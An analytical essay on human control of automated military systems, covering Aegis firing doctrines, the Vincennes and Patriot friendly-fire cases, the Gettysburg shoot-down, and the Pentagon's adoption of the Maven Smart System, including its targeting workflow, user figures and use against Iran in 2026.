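Aegis crews call a rule stored in the computer a "doctrine," and they can use several at once. One sends IFF queries to everything within a chosen area, another labels tracks by position, speed, course and IFF reply, and a third clears away false tracks caused by weather. Auto SM, named after the Navy's Standard Missile, works in approval mode, pointing out threatening targets and leaving a person to engage them, while Auto-Special works in veto mode.

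An Aegis captain can therefore set the conditions for firing before an attack. For example, a captain expecting missiles from one stretch of coast might have Aegis engage any track that comes from that direction, flies below 300 metres, exceeds 250 metres a second and does not identify itself as friendly. (These numbers are invented.) The captain would want to suspend the rule whenever friendly jets were due to return by that route.

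Montgomery writes that the captain's standard procedure in peacetime is to require an operator's permission. She also describes a key, the Fire Inhibit Switch, that disables the ship's missile launchers. Kahn and colleagues add that a user can halt an engagement that Auto-Special has started. It is less clear which officers may activate a rule without asking the captain.

When Patriot is in automatic mode, its crew watches the computer's tracks and labels and steps in if it is about to fire at the wrong thing. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006) call this supervisory control in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*. They point out that designers give a job to a computer because they think it will do better than people, yet rely on people to notice when it is wrong. People are bad at monitoring machines for long periods, and a crew with ten seconds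 to spare could check very little even if it was paying attention.

### Deciding by rule beforehand

A captain who activates Auto-Special uses the same authority as one who turns a firing key, but he authorizes the ship to destroy anything that fits a description, rather than a specific target, before he knows what will appear. He remains responsible for the result, even if nobody looks at the target before the ship fires.

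There is a good case for writing the rules in advance. A captain can write a rule when he is rested, discuss it with his officers and test it in an exercise, whereas in an attack he may be tired, frightened and short of time. Montgomery argues that policymakers who insist on human judgment assume people have more time than they do and better judgment than a machine. She thinks automation could protect ships better and spare more civilians, provided that sailors can predict what it will do and understand why.

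A rule can only use what the sensors measure. Speed, position and an IFF code do not reveal what a pilot intends, and a friendly jet with a broken transponder will fail to answer an IFF query, just as an enemy would. If the captain makes the rule narrow, some attackers will get through, but with a broad rule the system may kill some friends, and it will repeat the mistake with every aircraft that fits the rule.

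Rules for labelling tracks matter as much as rules for firing. In Auto SM or Patriot's semiautomatic mode, a person approves each engagement, but a computer may already have labelled the target as hostile. If crews nearly always fire at hostile tracks, whoever wrote the labelling rule has made most of the decision. People can also apply such a rule themselves. Under a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, crews who are short of time and have not received the right IFF reply are to assume that the contact is an enemy.

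### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing about 290 people. The airliner, an Airbus A300, was on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai. The best source is the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The US military was investigating its own mistake, and the report puts part of the blame on Iran. But its account of the flight rests on the ship's data tapes, and the crew of the frigate USS *Sides*, about 18 nautical miles away, also saw the aircraft climbing.

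The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off 27 minutes late from an airfield that Iran's air force also used. Aegis detected it 47 nautical miles away. As the airliner crossed the coast, an operator labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". Its IFF device was replying with the code 6760 in Mode III, which both civilian and military aircraft use.

The sailor in charge of identification then saw a different reply, Mode II code 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. He had selected the airliner on his screen, but he had to adjust the range of the separate IFF reader by hand, and for almost 90 seconds it stayed set to the area near the airfield. Radio signals were travelling unusually far that day, and Fogarty thought the code could have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor reported a possible F-14, and a crew member added that label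 to the track on the ship's large screens.

| | What the investigators established | What the crew reported or believed |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing throughout, at 12,950 feet when the first missile left | Descending, at about 7,800 feet |
| Speed | About 385 knots | About 445 knots |
| IFF reply | Mode III, code 6760 | Mode II, code 1100, as well as a Mode III code |
| Type | Airbus; Aegis had not identified it | F-14 fighter |
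| Route | Inside its airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from the centre | Off the usual route and moving to attack |

The tapes recorded the data in the Aegis computers and what most operators could read at their consoles, but not what Captain Will Rogers and his two senior officers had selected on their own displays. As a result, nobody can say exactly what Rogers was looking at.

The most puzzling error was over altitude. The large screens could not show it, so the crew had to read it from a small display and remember earlier readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Rogers received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away. Then the tactical information coordinator, who passed track information to the officers, began calling out that it was descending. Fogarty thought the coordinator might have confused range with altitude. Navy medical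 specialists suggested that he was so sure he was watching an F-14 attack that he unconsciously changed the data to fit, which they called "scenario fulfillment". One crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit, when it was falling into the sea.

Rogers had put his best air defence officer beside him for operations in the Gulf, and an inexperienced officer had taken over that officer's old post. The officer beside Rogers also had to report to headquarters by radio, which left him less time to check anything. His display would have shown the airliner climbing, but he repeated the coordinator's reports without looking at it. He told the investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable, and that the data had meant nothing to him. Rogers did not usually read the displays himself, because he thought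 his operators were better at it, and he was busy with the gunboats. General George Crist, the regional commander, called this practice "command by negation". NTDS officers had described the same habit twelve years earlier.

Rogers announced a rule for firing. When the aircraft was 28 nautical miles away, his crew told Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded US forces in the Gulf, that the ship would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned back. Less agreed but ordered a warning first. When the airliner reached 20 nautical miles, Rogers held his fire because his crew had detected no radar signals from a fighter. A computer with the same rule would have fired. The extra minute and a half did not help Rogers, because during that time he heard the false reports that the aircraft was descending. He then turned the firing key.

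The *Vincennes* was in approval mode, and several people took part in the approval. Less had consented, the crew got permission to point a fire-control radar at the airliner, a missile operator asked for confirmation of the order before pressing a button, and Rogers held the firing key. These steps added little protection because everyone relied on the same identification. Less had no usable live data from the ship, so he could not have checked the identification.

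The crew had reasons to doubt the identification. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge him. Two crew members on the *Sides* thought it was a civilian flight, and their captain judged it no threat to his ship. But the *Sides* was not fighting gunboats at the time, and the airliner was not heading straight for it.

The airliner never answered the warnings, and the ship's crew took its silence as a bad sign. The pilot was probably too busy talking to air traffic controllers to listen to the distress frequency. The wording of the warnings also didn't make clear which aircraft they were meant for.

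The senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the final report of a descent might have been pivotal. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on his computers. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that correct information would have changed the outcome. Even without the F-14 label, he wrote, the aircraft would have remained an assumed enemy flying towards the ship and not answering. If Crowe was right, the assumed-enemy label that an operator gave the airliner as it left the coast mattered more than the later mistakes.

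Some summaries of the case are inaccurate. Crowe first told the public that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor at more than 500 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. More recently, Kahn and colleagues wrote that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian, which the investigation contradicts. The computers held a Mode III code and an altitude consistent with an airliner, but military aircraft can use Mode III too, and Crowe pointed out that Aegis was never meant to identify an aircraft's type.

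Kahn and colleagues also describe the shoot-down as a case of bias against automation. It doesn't fit algorithm aversion well, because Aegis had not advised anyone to hold fire. The crew misread some of the system's data, ignored other data, and relied too heavily on a single IFF reading.

The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that nobody was disciplined, but the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised better displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. Fogarty recommended that the large screens show altitude and that the Navy find a way to make the IFF reader follow the selected track. He also wanted crews' exercises to include airliners.

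The Navy then began a research programme on decisions under stress. *Principles For Aiding Complex Military Decision Making* (Hutchins, Morrison and Kelly, 1996) traces the programme to the *Vincennes* and to the opposite mistake a year earlier, when the captain of USS *Stark* did not fire at an aircraft that went on to attack his ship. According to the paper, an officer would ideally weigh about twelve pieces of information about a contact. Aircraft above 20,000 feet are generally not a threat and those below 10,000 feet are more suspicious. Aircraft in between, as Flight 655 was when Rogers had to decide, are hard to judge.

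Hutchins and colleagues wanted displays to show how a track had changed over time, which would have made the airliner's climb obvious. They also wanted software to support how experienced officers think, which is to recognise a familiar pattern or build a story that explains the evidence. The *Vincennes* crew already had such a story, so the software would also need to draw attention to evidence that does not fit.

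### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. On 23 March a battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. An American F-16 later fired at a Patriot battery that its pilot had mistaken for an enemy missile site. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

According to Kahn and colleagues, the Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement Patriot's default mode on the grounds that crews have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. This mode, chosen for ballistic missiles, was poorly suited to skies full of friendly aircraft. But automatic fire cannot account for all the losses. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semiautomatic mode, and a person confirmed the engagement after the system misidentified a track.

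The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and found a series of human and technical failures. Kahn and colleagues report that the board criticised the system's displays, software and procedures, and the Army's general approach to operating it. The full review is classified, but Hawley and colleagues quote two of its recommendations. The board wanted crews to have more awareness and control of engagements, and to train on confusing situations with surprises they hadn't been briefed on.

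The crews had been taught to react fast and trust the system. Rote drills and Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged this. Kahn and colleagues quote one researcher's conclusion that a semiautomatic system with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. On this view, a system is semiautomatic in practice only if the person approving its recommendations can recognise a wrong one. The semiautomatic cases are much better examples of automation bias than the *Vincennes* is.

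### John Hawley's work on Patriot crews

After the war, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study how Patriot crews worked. He worried about a lack of vigilance and what he called "absolute trust in automation". John Hawley and his colleagues spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 reading documents, interviewing people around Fort Bliss and watching crews train. They recommended that the Army give operators a real part in overseeing engagements and reconsider how much expertise the job required.

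Hawley and colleagues (2006) define "positive human control" as a firing decision based on conscious problem-solving rather than automatic acceptance of the system's recommendation. This is stricter than approval mode, which an operator can satisfy by pressing a button. It is also much harder to check, because a log of button presses doesn't record how much thought went into them.

Hawley and colleagues blame much of the problem on training. Patriot crews practised set drills with known answers, which prepared them for days when everything worked but did not teach them to recognise when the computer had misidentified a track. Hawley and colleagues add that courses moved everyone along at the same pace whether or not they had learned the material, that standards were vague, and that students received too little feedback. The Army's training schedules and career patterns also left little time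 to develop real experts.

Hawley and colleagues argued that automation often makes training harder, because the operator has to understand both the air battle and the computer's likely mistakes. They recommended teaching the routine work thoroughly first, then adding exercises with unreliable equipment and unexpected events. They doubted that these exercises would succeed unless the Army dealt with the obstacles of time, quality and motivation.

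This is informed professional judgment, not a measurement of how often crews accept wrong advice. The researchers worked for the Army, and the general who invited them already suspected that crews trusted the system too much. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions, but it examined the same few incidents. Still, unlike the choice of mode, the researchers' explanation accounts for why having a person confirm the shot failed to prevent it.

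### Does the Army and Navy comparison hold up?

Kahn and colleagues argue that the Army and Navy ran similar systems in very different ways. The Army's guidance and training favoured the computer's decisions, while the Navy had several qualified sailors help identify a track and told them to expect equipment faults. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the Army's failures came from trusting the machine too much, and the Navy's from people misreading a machine that was working properly.

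This explains the kinds of mistakes fairly well. The evidence is better for the Army, because its guidance on automatic mode came out the year before the shoot-downs. For the Navy, Kahn and colleagues rely on a 1991 training manual, which came out three years after the *Vincennes* incident and may reflect lessons from it. But earlier evidence also supports their view. NTDS officers were already resisting automatic weapon assignment in 1976, and Rogers's crew relied more on each other's spoken reports than on their displays.

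The comparison cannot show which approach is safer. It covers one Navy shoot-down and the Army's incidents fifteen years later, all chosen because something went wrong. There is no count of how many friendly or civilian aircraft each service correctly left alone, or how many attackers it stopped. The crews also faced different problems. Rogers had to distinguish enemy aircraft from airliners while fighting boats, and Patriot crews had to be ready for ballistic missiles while their own side's aircraft flew overhead.

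The same difference may explain why the services used different modes. The Army had a practical reason for automatic fire, since ballistic missiles leave so little time. If time matters most, Navy captains would also turn to automatic fire when they expect fast missiles, but if habit matters more, they would still ask for human approval. Montgomery's account partly supports the first explanation, because she writes that the Navy's peacetime training favours human judgment but its wartime training requires trust in the machine.

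Authority is a less convincing explanation for the difference, because neither service formally took away its crews' power to stop an engagement. However, by making automatic fire the default in its guidance, the Army took over part of a decision that a battery's crew would otherwise have made during the battle.

### USS Gettysburg and the 2026 war with Iran

In December 2024 the Houthis, who control much of Yemen, were firing drones and missiles at the aircraft carrier USS *Harry S. Truman* and its escorts in the Red Sea. Early on 22 December one of those escorts, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, shot down an F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier. Both crew members ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

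TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that those aboard the cruiser mistook a jet coming in to land for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile. The pilot saw the cruiser's missile and assumed it was meant for a Houthi weapon until it turned towards him. A crew that makes this mistake will also think it has less time to decide, and so feel much less able to wait and check.

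The Navy released its 152-page investigation in December 2025. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a quick series of missteps that followed a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment, and reports that the cruiser narrowly missed a second jet. The Navy also blamed a lack of integrated training, according to Janes. Officials said the shoot-down was preventable despite the pressure of combat, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

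These findings resemble what Hawley and colleagues found in the Army, which makes it harder to treat overreliance on the machine as the Army's problem and human error as the Navy's. Poor preparation can lead to either. But the reported findings do not establish whether *Gettysburg*'s Aegis was in approval or veto mode, so the case is not good evidence for or against automatic fire.

In another friendly-fire incident, during the war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, while Iran was attacking with aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. US Central Command (CENTCOM) said in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that Kuwaiti air defences had shot them down by mistake and that all six crew members were safe. It gave no cause, because the investigation had just begun.

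The "air defences" responsible may have been Kuwaiti fighters rather than missile batteries on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the incident who suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18. Central Command declined to comment. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relayed a similar report from the Wall Street Journal. TWZ could not confirm it but thought the damage to one of the jets was consistent with an attack from the air. If a Kuwaiti pilot fired the missiles, automatic fire from a ground battery did not cause the losses.

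## How the Maven Smart System spread from one corps to the whole US military

American drones in Iraq and Afghanistan recorded far more video than analysts could watch, so some went unwatched, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). In April 2017, Deputy Defence Secretary Robert Work set up Project Maven to analyse some of the footage with machine learning. Google supplied the early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir joined soon afterwards. The Maven Smart System (Maven) is the software platform that grew out of the project. It displays what the project's image-recognition models detect, along with data from many other sources.

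### A corps that wanted targets faster

The Army first assigned a military intelligence brigade to work with Project Maven, but the project's head, a Marine intelligence officer, Colonel Drew Cukor, wanted analysts who found a target to be able to pass it directly to the people who could fire at it. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how Cukor found two allies in XVIII Airborne Corps, headquartered at Fort Bragg, North Carolina: the corps commander, General Michael Kurilla, and Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, an artillery officer who also understood software and government contracts.

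The corps deploys to crises at short notice, and it sent troops to Europe within 48 hours of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Army artillery staffs like the one at its headquarters had no easy access to satellite images. They gathered data, asked for permission to fire and matched ammunition to targets largely by hand. Kurilla judged the project by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets, more than by whether the engineers delivered particular features on schedule. This left O'Callaghan free to change direction when something didn't help.

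The first trial, in August 2020, went poorly. Probasco quotes one soldier as saying that using AI for artillery "don't work". The corps held another exercise anyway, which suggests that armed forces don't simply adopt what works better.

These exercises became a series called Scarlet Dragon. It started in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and now takes place three times a year, according to the Department of War's *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*. (The Pentagon has used the name Department of War since 2025.) Participants practise the whole targeting cycle, starting with simple simulations and ending with live rounds fired at practice targets. In December 2025, for example, soldiers loaded a rocket launcher onto a transport aircraft while receiving target data through Maven.

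Development followed a 90-day cycle timed to the exercises. Engineers changed the software, soldiers tried it, and the engineers addressed the soldiers' complaints in the next cycle. The contracts set goals instead of fixed requirements, and the contractor ECS Federal could quickly hire and drop subcontractors. At least 21 companies took part, and sometimes two did the same job so the corps could compare the results. Palantir was a subcontractor before it became a joint lead contractor.

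During exercises, company engineers worked alongside soldiers and marines, teaching them the system and noting what frustrated them. Some engineers went abroad with the corps. Soldiers once noticed that an algorithm was performing worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy fall. Patriot crews in 2003 had much more trouble recognising when their system was wrong. It probably helped that the corps was practising, because in an exercise somebody knows where the targets really are and can spot mistakes quickly.

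The corps also worked closely with Maven's engineers, whereas officers who used the Naval Tactical Data System had to wait for programmers ashore to change its rules. Probasco credits this close contact for a workflow that suited the corps's standard procedures. The corps was changing those procedures in the same 90-day cycles, so some of the fit came about during development. Requests to strike a target still went up the chain of command for approval. Maven's success in the corps is therefore consistent with both the explanation from habit and the explanation from authority, and does little to distinguish between them.

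People in military intelligence lost the most when Maven moved from intelligence analysis to artillery, because the move diverted money from their plans. Probasco's interviewees remembered friction between the intelligence and artillery communities. The dispute was about budgets and priorities, and neither side was losing the right to approve strikes.

Probasco studied the corps under an agreement between CSET (her institution), the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and the corps, which shared data and let the researchers watch its training. Most of her interviewees had helped build or run the system. Her study is a good source on how the corps developed Maven, but she chose the case because it had succeeded and did not set out to test how well the software performs.

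### One target, from detection to strike

Suppose a satellite photographs a rocket launcher behind a warehouse. An image-recognition model labels the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on the analyst's screen. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. The analyst checks the label and, with a few clicks, turns the detection into a target record that other staff can work on.

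Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, publicly demonstrated the next steps in March 2026, and DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* quotes his commentary. Once someone decides to act on the target, the software proposes ways to strike it, and the user picks one. According to CSIS, the user can also compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The table combines these accounts with Probasco's description of the corps's version.

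| Stage | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Labels the launcher in the image | Whether the label is right |
| Nomination | Opens a target record and passes it between staff | Whether the launcher is a lawful target, and how urgent it is |
| Approval | Sends the request up the chain of command | Whether to strike |
| Choice of weapon | Ranks the aircraft or batteries that could do it | Which one to use |
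| Order | Formats the order and sends it to the firing unit | Whether to release the order |
| Assessment | Shows new images of the site | Whether the strike worked |

Palantir maintains that its software does not make lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to a Reuters report carried by Newsmax, *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). That matches approval mode as defined here. However, the public demonstrations do not show the approver's rank or whether one person may approve several stages. CSIS describes a single "user" who selects the target, compares weapons and orders the strike. A headquarters where an analyst, a lawyer and a colonel each examine the target is better protected against mistakes than one where a single officer does everything, though a human approves the strike in both.

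Several approvals may not prevent a mistake if every approver relies on the same yellow box. The officers who approved the *Vincennes*'s missile all depended on one wrong identification. An approver who can open the original image or compare it with a radar track is better able to catch an error. Maven should make these checks easier because it can put many sources on one map, but busy officers may not do them.

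Palantir has since added large language models, which can answer questions about the data and suggest courses of action. Until now these have come from Anthropic, an AI company in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), cited by CSIS, an unnamed official claims that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Together, the two gains would make targeting fifty times faster, but the official gives no measurements for either.

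### Did 20 people do the work of 2,000?

The best-known claim about Maven is that it let 20 people do what had taken 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco wrote in 2024 that the corps had matched the performance of the invasion's time-critical targeting cell, which many people regard as the most efficient in US military history. The corps's cell had roughly 20 people, whereas the older one "benefitted from more than two thousand staff members".

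The claim has broadened with repetition. In 2026 Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people had done targeting *work* that once required 2,000, and they used "20 do the work of 2,000" as a standard for other tasks. Tom's Hardware described comparable targeting *output*. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022, while CSIS dates it to exercises in 2023 and 2024.

Probasco does not define "performance". It might mean the number of targets per hour, the time from detection to firing, or the share of targets staff identified correctly. She also gives no source for the 2,000 figure and says it would be inappropriate to publish details of the system. Because the corps provided the data, nobody outside the project can repeat the comparison.

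The two groups also probably did not do the same job. The 2003 cell worked during a war against an enemy who was trying to hide, while the corps was firing at practice targets. The older cell's work was also harder to the extent that it was directing aircraft. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco themselves write that planning air strikes is significantly more complex than planning artillery and missile fire, because aircraft need crews, escorts and refuelling.

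The two headcounts may not cover the same kinds of people either. The phrase "benefitted from" suggests that the 2,000 included people who supported the cell from outside. The 20 apparently exclude the company engineers, the people who trained the image-recognition models and the staff who maintained the data feeds. Some of the labour may have moved from the headquarters to companies and agencies that the comparison does not count.

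Still, a large saving is plausible. Cukor told an interviewer in March 2026 that before this technology, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If the software eliminated all the gathering, the same people could do about 33 times as much analysis, a third of the claimed hundredfold gain. The rest would have to come from faster analysis, a simpler task or a different way of counting people.

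### A thousand decisions an hour

Probasco also reported that Army leaders hoped to use Maven to make 1,000 good tactical decisions an hour. These decisions would include rejecting targets, so this would not mean 1,000 strikes an hour.

At 1,000 decisions an hour, an officer who has to approve every one has 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people share the decisions equally, each person has 72 seconds per decision. If each target needs checks from two different people in the group, the time falls to 36 seconds per check. These figures leave no time for breaks, or for cases that take ten minutes because the launcher is parked next to a school.

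An officer may be able to reject a duplicate or a burnt-out vehicle in a minute or so, but could do little more than read the label in 3.6 seconds. The goal is therefore hard to meet with a single approver. A corps could spread the authority to approve strikes across many officers, or its commander could write rules in advance that settle the easy cases, as an Aegis captain does for incoming missiles. Either would change who decides, or when, even if the software still required a click.

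Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in March 2026 that Maven could generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware. Generating recommendations is much easier than deciding on them, since a computer can produce them faster than anyone can read them. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders impressed by the software's speed may underestimate how many people and how much time the remaining judgments need.

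### From one corps to every command

Maven spread as officers moved to new posts. Kurilla later led US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, and promoted the same approach there. By 2024, Central Command's version of Maven drew on 179 data sources. Kurilla's successor at the corps, General Chris Donahue, also supported the project. Stanley was a lead for Project Maven at the Pentagon before he took charge of the office that now oversees the system.

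Real operations and shared exercises also helped Maven spread. According to Tom's Hardware, US forces used Maven in the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 and to supply target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022. Other services brought their own software to the Scarlet Dragon exercise in October 2021. A Marine headquarters, II Marine Expeditionary Force, was the Army's first partner from another service.

In May 2024 the Pentagon gave Palantir a five-year contract worth up to $480 million. The contract would extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A year later the Pentagon raised the ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion. A ceiling is the most the government may spend under a contract, so it shows what officials expected to need. The Tom's Hardware headline mistakenly gives the figure as $13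 billion, but the article itself says $1.3 billion. Palantir's software now also handles some of the data in Next Generation Command and Control, a system the Army is developing for its divisions.

NATO acquired a version of Maven in March 2025. Some NATO members had already joined a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023, where they could use Maven because it limits what each user sees by role and security clearance. CSIS reports that Palantir has since added a tool that helps staff apply the rules on what information they may release to allies, which is slow work.

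Poland has bought Maven for all its armed forces, under the name Saturn, for about $300 million over five years. According to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*, the purchase followed three years of talks, tests and exercises. The Polish defence minister, Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz, stressed that the servers, encryption keys and data would belong to Poland alone. He was responding to a worry, which American headquarters don't have, that a foreign supplier might control information Polish commanders depend on.

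Orders from above were probably not the main cause of adoption in the US. Work's initiative supplied money and protection at the start, but a corps developed the system, and every combatant command had licences before the Pentagon ordered the services to treat Maven as permanent. Probasco told DefenseScoop that it was growing "because people like it".

### Accounts and users

Officials and journalists have given several figures for the number of users, and they do not all count the same thing.

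| Date | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | About 5,000 active users | Implied by Tom's Hardware, which says the number later quadrupled to 20,000 |
| 2024 | "Tens of thousands" of users | Palantir's chief technology officer, speaking to Congress |
| May 2025 | More than 20,000 active users | The NGA |
| January 2026 | About 50,000 people | James Mazol, a senior Pentagon official |
| September 2026 | Over 100,000 people | Mazol |

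Palantir's 2024 claim does not match the NGA's count of active users a year later. Shyam Sankar, the company's chief technology officer, may have been counting everyone with access. He was also asking Congress for more money at the time.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Mazol gave his figures at a conference and linked the recent growth to the war with Iran. His explanation fits the absolute numbers, since Maven gained about 30,000 users in the eight months before January 2026 and about 50,000 in the eight months after. But proportional growth slowed, with the number of users multiplying by 2.5 in the first period and by about 2 in the second. If the figures are comparable, Maven's rapid spread began in peacetime and continued during the war, so wartime urgency alone can't explain it.

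The difference between access and use is clearer in the Marine Corps. Terrill, writing for Military Times, reports that a licence effective from 1 October 2026 lets all its commands, including the reserves, get Maven accounts. Before that, only certain units could use Maven, and only on a network for secret information. In the message announcing the change, the Marine Corps also told commands to appoint someone to lead the work of putting Maven into use, according to The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*. This suggests that it does not expect accounts alone to change anything.

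The Marine Corps said that about 5,500 marines used Maven in the month before a training summit in August 2026. That count presumably includes marines who looked at a map once as well as those who worked in Maven all day. Marines have replaced their manual process for filing situation reports with a Maven application, which is better evidence of adoption.

Several headquarters led by three- and four-star officers now brief from Maven's displays instead of making slides, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. Stanley said in September 2026 that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, Defense One reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. He added that the organisations doing best with AI were changing how they operate instead of automating what they already did. His observation counts against the view that forces adopt what suits their habits, unless those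 organisations began with their familiar routines and changed them later, as the corps seems to have done.

### The Feinberg memorandum

On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to make Maven a program of record by the end of September. A program of record has its own continuing budget line and formal requirements. Until then Palantir's platform had depended on more temporary arrangements, although the NGA's part of Project Maven had been a program of record since 2023.

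Feinberg moved oversight of the platform from the NGA to Stanley's office, the Chief Digital and AI Office, and gave the two organisations 30 days to do it. The Army was to handle future contracts. His four-page memorandum contains nearly two dozen instructions in all. He argued that the change would bring stable money, rigorous testing and clear responsibility for results. He also wanted AI-enabled decision-making to become "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's long-running plan to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies, according to DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2*. (CJADC2 is the plan's abbreviation.)

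Probasco saw a danger in Maven's spread without formal training. She explained that the services do not usually organise training and maintenance until a system becomes a program of record. But she also thought that Maven's lack of structure had let it grow faster than it would have as a program of record from the start. Formal requirements tend to slow down processes like the 90-day cycles in which O'Callaghan could change his goals.

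A former senior defence official raised a different concern with DefenseScoop. The official considered using Maven to run operations "fundamentally different" from using it to share information and build a picture of the situation. Program-of-record status might encourage commanders to run operations from it. The official also feared that the Pentagon would be tied to Palantir for a decade if all other platforms came to depend on Maven. Neither change requires new rules on who may approve a strike, but a commander who runs everything through one company's software has less freedom to work in another way.

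It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the September deadline. Feinberg had allowed the research and engineering office to adjust the timetable if any step threatened to interrupt service to the forces. On 22 September, eight days before the deadline, Harper still described the change as something Feinberg had directed and did not say it was complete.

The Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network, in the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026. But Congress was funding the government through a stopgap law that ran until 11 December, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, and one analyst expected the defence budget to slip to early 2027. So even if officials finished their part on time, Maven began the year without the new money that was supposed to make it permanent.

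### Use against Iran

American forces relied heavily on Maven in Operation Epic Fury, their 2026 campaign against Iran. US officials have said that the forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours.

| Period | Targets struck | Average per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.4 minutes |
| First 96 hours | More than 2,000 | 500 | 2.9 minutes |
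| First 38 days | 13,000 | 342 | 4.2 minutes |

The intervals are weak evidence of how long anyone spent on a target. If 20 teams reviewed targets at the same time, each could have spent nearly an hour per target and still kept up the pace of the first four days. Staff may also have prepared many targets months before the war.

The totals suggest that strikes slowed after the first day and then held steady. If about 1,000 of the first 2,000 strikes came on the first day, the next three days averaged about 330 a day, and the 34 days after that averaged about 320. These figures are approximate because two of the official totals are minimums. The high first-day count seems to reflect a force working through an existing list of targets, so the later pace is probably a better guide to what it could sustain. Weapons supplies and the number of available aircraft would also have limited that pace,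 however quickly the software found targets.

CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase on what was possible before Maven, which would put the earlier limit at about 100 targets a day. Yet Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that the existing process for planning air strikes, which is older than Maven, routinely handles hundreds of targets in each daily cycle. A factor of ten therefore seems too high, though the software may well have made the campaign faster.

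Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor at Central Command, wrote during the war that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or even days. A former official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war.

The strike totals do not show whether human review was careful, because they would count a wrongly identified building the same way as a missile launcher. A better test would compare the targets that reviewers approved with what was really there, and count how often reviewers rejected a recommendation.

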